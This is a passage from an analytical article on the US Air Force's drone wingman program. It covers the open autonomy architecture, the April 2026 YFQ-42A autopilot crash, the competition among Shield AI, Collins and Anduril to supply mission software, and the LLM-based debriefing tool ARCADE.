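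Bradley said that Shield AI can integrate Hivemind with a new aircraft in weeks and gets faster each time. Shield AI sells Hivemind, so it has an interest in giving a short estimate. Jason Levin, Anduril's senior vice president of engineering, called integrating another company's autonomy software a "significant technical endeavor", although he credited A-GRA with making it quick. The two companies worked closely for several months before Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A. They tested the connection repeatedly in simulation, first with software alone and later with aircraft hardware included.

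In October 2026, Shield AI said Hivemind had helped Honeywell Aerospace achieve autonomous flight in six weeks instead of an estimated 54, according to Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*. The aircraft, a multirotor drone, followed a planned route and went around a no-fly zone. Nobody repeated the work without Hivemind for comparison. The result suggests that Hivemind's tools help a new team get started, but it is a poor basis for estimating how long a fighter-class jet would take.

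Loading software that engineers have already integrated with that type of aircraft may well take only hours. The first integration seems to take weeks or months. None of the estimates clearly includes retuning and retesting the tactics for a different aircraft, and none includes a price, so low cost is the least supported claim in the vendor-lock argument.

### The April crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A joint review by General Atomics and the Air Force traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). General Atomics corrected the software and announced on 21 May that the YFQ-42A was flying again.

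The fault was in flight autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explained that the autopilot is part of that layer and separate from the mission autonomy that Collins and Shield AI are developing.

General Atomics had designed the autopilot specifically for the YFQ-42A. David Alexander, the president of its aircraft business, said the company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 times, but on drones that do not maneuver hard. The new autopilot had flown only about 43 times, he told Trimble in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. This autopilot has to allow sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, so it must limit each command and adjust that limit for speed.

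Trimble describes it as a nonlinear inversion autopilot. This kind of autopilot starts with the desired motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards to the control movements that will produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance point, the control movements will be wrong too.

The crash is consistent with the case for separating the layers, because General Atomics could correct its autopilot without asking Collins to rewrite Sidekick's tactics. But A-GRA makes only mission autonomy replaceable. Flight autonomy comes with the aircraft, so the Air Force had to wait for General Atomics to fix it. The program kept moving mainly because the Air Force was also paying for a second type of aircraft, a more expensive safeguard than a common interface. During the pause, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit flew that aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, on several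 sorties from Edwards Air Force Base.

The pause was also a chance to use A-GRA's main selling point, the ability to move software between aircraft, because it grounded the only CCA on which Sidekick is known to have flown. If moving software were as easy as the Air Force suggests on its web page, Collins could have continued flying Sidekick on the YFQ-44A, but it does not appear to have done so. This is only weak evidence against A-GRA, because Anduril's aircraft were busy and the Air Force may have preferred to wait.

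The U.S. Air Force argued in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that programs can update mission software quickly "without impacting airworthiness". That is true only if flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safe whatever mission autonomy commands. After 43 flights, the autopilot has handled few combinations of maneuvers, and new mission software may command others. General Atomics did not attribute the crash to a command from mission autonomy, but the crash showed that flight autonomy, which the Air Force wants to leave unchanged when it updates mission software, was not yet finished.

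### What a common interface leaves open

The most practical objection to the vendor-lock argument is that a shared interface does not ensure that software will perform as well on one aircraft as on another. Tactics tuned for the YFQ-44A might have to change for the YFQ-42A, just as they might when an agent moves from an F-16 to a drone. Both aircraft would accept the same command, so the software could comply fully with the standard and still lose the fight. Jensen has acknowledged that software packages meeting the A-GRA baseline are not equally good.

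Defenders of A-GRA can reply that suppliers would have to do this tuning under any arrangement, and that the standard spares them from also rebuilding the connections. Practicing on both aircraft in simulation should also expose some of the differences early. This is a fair reply, but it means that A-GRA only reduces the cost of changing suppliers, by an amount that depends on how much of the work is tuning.

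Another objection is that owning A-GRA does not give the government rights to the algorithms inside Hivemind, Sidekick or Lattice. If a supplier went out of business or refused to make a change, the Air Force might not be able to take over the code and continue developing it. The Air Force's answer is that it can buy a competing company's package that fits the same interface. It also has the government-owned software that flew on the MQ-20, although there is no public evidence that this software could do a CCA's job.

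Competition protects the Air Force only while a good alternative exists. If the Air Force used one package for five years, its pilots built their tactics around it, and the other suppliers lost interest, the interface would still be open but a replacement would be years behind. To avoid this, the Air Force would have to keep paying at least one rival to stay current, or rely on companies to fund that work themselves, as Anduril seems to have done with Lattice.

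The aircraft makers' role is also awkward, because they install the mission autonomy and Anduril sells its own. Anduril had to help Hivemind work well on the YFQ-44A while developing a competitor to it. Nothing suggests that Anduril held Hivemind back, and the February flight is evidence of cooperation. But an aircraft maker could comply fully with A-GRA and still give its own software team more engineering help, earlier access to the aircraft or better data on how it handles. Publishing the standard helps outsiders spot a connection that does not comply. It is less useful against slow cooperation, which the Air Force would have to police through its contracts.

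## How the Air Force is choosing its software suppliers

A-GRA makes it possible to change software suppliers, but the Air Force still has to find good ones and keep them interested. Its approach, which it calls "software sold separately", is to hold one competition for the CCA aircraft and another for the mission autonomy. A company can win either without the other. Usually, the manufacturer of a military aircraft supplies the software or picks a subcontractor to write it.

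The Air Force licenses the software under an unusual payment arrangement. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service will pay the full license fee only if the software gives operators a combat capability that meets their needs. A supplier that ignores pilots' complaints should therefore earn less, but the announcement doesn't specify how much of the fee is at risk, so the strength of that incentive is unclear. Payment is also supposed to depend on "combat performance", which can only mean performance in tests and exercises until the drones are used in combat.

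Helfrich told the AFA panel that he bristles when people ask whether the mission autonomy will be ready on day one. He expects the first version to be a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth using, and wants suppliers to keep improving it.

### From five secret names to six public ones

The Air Force first picked software suppliers in 2024. That July, Brig. Gen. Jason Voorheis, who then ran the purchases that Helfrich runs now, told reporters that five companies had received contracts a few months earlier. *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024) reports that he would not name them, citing security. Voorheis wanted a "robust" marketplace of suppliers that Increment 2, the other services and foreign partners could also use.

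In February 2026 the Air Force named two suppliers, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, part of the defense company RTX. Shield AI's Hivemind made its first CCA flight later that month. The work had started long before the announcement. Shield AI's Ben Bradley wrote in March that he had been close to CCA development for nearly seven years. By contrast, Calibre Defence's *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* took the short gap between the announcement and the flight as a sign of rapid development.

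On 17 June the Air Force gave six-year contracts to Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. The contracts let it order licenses from any of the companies but do not guarantee them work. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money to develop their software for Increment 1. The Air Force said it chose them based on their ability to meet its schedule and cost requirements.

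Anduril was new among the three. Its software, Lattice, was not in the Increment 1 contest in February, and Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that nobody had confirmed Anduril as one of the original five. The Air Force never published the 2024 list, so outsiders can't tell whether the June group is the original five plus Anduril or a different set of companies.

### Two rounds of six months

Helfrich explained the contest to reporters in June, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. The three companies have six months to get as close as they can to the standard for *initial operating capability*, when a first unit can use the drones in operations. The Air Force will then assess each company's progress and keep one or two of them for another six months. By summer 2027, the software has to meet the standard, and the Air Force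 will choose one company as the primary supplier for Increment 1.

The Air Force does not appear to have announced a decision by 5 December 2026. That fits the schedule, since six months from the June awards is mid-December.

The exercise Emerald Flag is due the same month. Trevithick (2026) reports in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that it will be the drones' first large exercise and will let the Air Force test how they work with crewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* links the exercise to progress on the autonomy software. The Air Force could take the results into account, although a decision in mid-December would leave little time to study them.

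Keeping two companies after the first round would preserve competition in the second. If the Air Force keeps only one, it will in effect have picked its supplier half a year early, and that company will have no funded rival in the second round.

### Sidekick, Hivemind and Lattice

Most public information about the software comes from the companies selling it, and Shield AI has released the most. It calls its Hivemind software an "AI pilot". In *Beyond the Airframe*, Bradley (2026) wrote that Hivemind has run on more than 20 kinds of platform, including a helicopter. He also wrote that it understands a commander's intent, keeps adapting when the data link fails and "demonstrated full mission autonomy" on the YFQ-44A.

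The Air Force has made more modest claims. Helfrich said in February that Hivemind and Sidekick had both performed as expected, and Jensen was still comparing mission autonomy to a student learning the basics. A short list of test points could not have demonstrated full mission autonomy if the term means doing a fighter pilot's job. Bradley may mean only that Hivemind directed the aircraft without help during those tests.

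Collins has disclosed much less about Sidekick. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it flew on "three or four" platforms during classified development. Calibre Defence reported that the YFQ-42A, the aircraft Sidekick flies, had already flown in a mixed formation, apparently with crewed fighters. That report is hard to reconcile with Helfrich's remarks on 25 February, when he was still planning to fly F-22s with an actual CCA later in the year.

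Of the three, Lattice has the shortest public record of flying a CCA. Helfrich described the February flight on which Lattice took over from Hivemind, but he did not name Lattice or rate its performance, so the account of its success is Anduril's own. In a blog post, Levin hinted that the company had paid for the work itself.

A ranking of the three by what they have announced would partly reflect publicity, because Shield AI publicizes its tests of Hivemind and Collins developed Sidekick largely in secret. Hivemind would come first in such a ranking, particularly after it flew several CCA in formation in October.

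Neither the companies nor the Air Force seem to have disclosed how much each package relies on machine learning and how much on written rules. With written rules, an engineer might specify that the drone turns away when a missile comes within a certain distance. With machine learning, engineers would train the software on thousands of simulated fights, and it would learn when turning away helps. Learned tactics may be better, but they are harder to predict and correct. A supplier could also combine the two by using learned tactics within fixed limits on where the drone may fly.

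Companies use the label "AI pilot" for both kinds of software, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Jensen said that engineers at demonstrations search through code and results to find out why the software acted as it did. That suggests people can read at least some of the logic, but engineers would also look through the results of a learned system.

### Teaching and grading the software

The Experimental Operations Unit does much of the practical evaluation of suppliers. Jensen, who flew MQ-9 drones, started the unit with an F-35 pilot. Both had taught or tested tactics. He told the AFA panel that new military equipment typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach its users, and that his unit is aiming for two or three. The unit's members talk to the software suppliers almost daily.

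Ideally, Jensen would like his people to fly the drone, send the supplier a correction if they dislike something it did, and have new software the next morning. He admitted that this "might be a little ways off". An overnight correction seems easier for a written rule than for learned behavior, which the supplier might have to retrain. In both cases, someone has to check that the correction has not broken something else.

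Software can lose an old skill when its supplier changes it, so the unit can't assume that a program that once passed the basic tests still would. The comparison with a student pilot is a little misleading here, because a student who has learned to stay in the assigned airspace rarely forgets how after a lesson on missiles. But unlike a student, software can quickly repeat the same test a thousand times in simulation.

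The unit also has to separate the quality of the software from that of the aircraft. Jensen said that neither the packages nor the platforms are equal. Of the two CCA prototypes, Sidekick is known to have flown only General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Hivemind and Lattice only Anduril's aircraft. If Hivemind does better than Sidekick in an exercise, the reason could be the tactics, the aircraft's handling or more flying time, since the April crash grounded the YFQ-42A for about six weeks. The obvious remedy would be to run all three packages on both aircraft, at least in simulation.

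Pilots' trust is another measure, but it is hard to interpret. Helfrich described pilots who wanted every detail at first and later asked for less, which is good for their workload. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level directives" to Anduril's drone in flight in October, which fits the broader orders that Helfrich described. But Helfrich's pilots had gained their confidence from hundreds of simulated runs, so they had good reason to trust the software in situations the simulator contained and less reason to trust it against an enemy who does something new. A pilot who has stopped asking for details may also take longer to notice a mistake.

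Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, has argued that people must be able to assess the software's inputs and outputs intuitively. A pilot is too busy to do much of that during a fight, so the explanation of the software's behavior has to come afterward.

### Asking the software why

Fighter pilots spend a lot of time on the *debrief*, the meeting after a flight in which they work out what went wrong. Jensen described looking a wingman in the eye and repeatedly asking why until the group finds the cause. He sorts the causes into errors of perception, decision and execution.

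Suppose a drone turns away from an enemy too early. It may have mistaken a decoy for a missile, which is an error of perception. It may have identified the situation correctly but responded too cautiously, an error of decision. Or it may have selected a gentle turn but executed a sharp one, an error of execution. The software supplier would mainly be responsible for fixing the first two, through better handling of sensor data or better tactics. The third could be the aircraft maker's problem, because flight autonomy carries out the turn. Without a proper debrief, the Air Force could send the complaint to the wrong company.

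Helfrich told the panel that his teams use a mission autonomy laboratory to learn which commands and which parts of the software's logic they can extract for a debrief. He compared the laboratory to an "orange wired" version of the Joint Simulation Environment, the military's detailed simulator for air combat. Engineers use orange wiring for the instruments they add to test aircraft, so he presumably meant a simulator equipped to record what the software does.

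MIT's Lincoln Laboratory is building a tool that lets pilots ask questions about such records in ordinary language. The Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine (ARCADE) draws its answers from the mission plan and the flight data. The idea came from an earlier laboratory project, which researchers began after an MQ-9 unit showed them how much pilots depend on debriefs. The team gave Jensen's unit a prototype in early July. The year was most likely 2026, since Jensen was still describing such a tool as a wish in February.

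Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, said the aim is to let pilots query the data as if the drone's pilot were in the room. He said pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but ARCADE would save time because a debrief may involve dozens of questions.

ARCADE is separate from the software that flew the drone, so it has to reconstruct the reason for a turn from whatever the mission autonomy recorded. A human wingman who explains a turn is at least the person who made it. If the record shows that a rule about missile distance triggered the turn, ARCADE can report that. But if a learned system recorded only what its sensors detected and what it did next, ARCADE can offer only a likely reason, which may be wrong.

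Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledged that language models make things up and that commercial ones don't use the language of Air Force pilots. He said the team has made advances on both problems but gave no error rates. A useful test would be to plant known faults in the mission autonomy and measure how often ARCADE identifies the right one. A fluent wrong answer could do more harm than no answer, because the supplier might change something that was working.

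### One winner and continuous competition

The Air Force says it wants continuous competition, and it also plans to choose one primary supplier next summer. Having one would let pilots learn a single set of habits, and the suppliers' engineers and Jensen's unit could concentrate on improving one product. Epperson told the AFA panel that crews will have to adapt as the software changes, and changing suppliers would presumably require more adjustment than an update.

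Helfrich responds that the Air Force can reverse its choice. It can order licenses from any of the six companies, and it plans a large fly-off "at the three-year point" to decide whether to stay with the winner, DefenseScoop reported. He also told reporters that the six could compete for other work, such as a future command-and-control project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

If the three years run from the June 2026 contracts, the fly-off will be around mid-2029. By then the company the Air Force originally chose will have had about two years of corrections from the pilots who use its software. The other companies will have had little of that unless the Air Force buys some of their licenses or pays them to keep flying. The fly-off could therefore easily confirm the original choice, even if another company had better ideas.

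Gen. Dale White has said that "the door never remains closed" to a company eliminated from a competition, although the company may have to continue without government money. Anduril's Lattice, for example, went from outside the contest to a funded place in four months, but Anduril had its own CCA to test it on. Lockheed Martin has a six-year contract but no Increment 1 aircraft, so it would find the same route much harder.

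### Anduril on both sides

Anduril now builds one of the two aircraft and is also competing to supply the software for both. Shield AI, one of Anduril's two funded software rivals, has made its known CCA prototype flights on Anduril's jet.

The two companies did cooperate in February, but Anduril had less to lose then, because its own software, Lattice, was not in the contest and a good flight by Hivemind also made the YFQ-44A look good. Since June, Anduril may lose a software contract if Hivemind flies well. The October formation flight is therefore more interesting evidence of cooperation. If Hivemind was flying Anduril's aircraft, which seems likely given the pairing, the companies were still working together after they became direct rivals.

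The Air Force does not seem to have addressed this conflict of interest directly. Its general response is to hold separate competitions and require all six suppliers to comply with A-GRA continuously. Compliance keeps the connection open, but it does not guarantee Anduril's rivals the same help and data that Anduril's own software team gets.

Barring aircraft makers from the software contest would have been impractical because only Collins would have been left. Four of the six companies bid to build the Increment 1 aircraft, and Shield AI is developing its own combat drone, the X-BAT. A more workable safeguard would be to give every software supplier the same handling data and the same number of flights on each aircraft, and to let Jensen's unit, which sells neither aircraft nor software, report on whether they got them.
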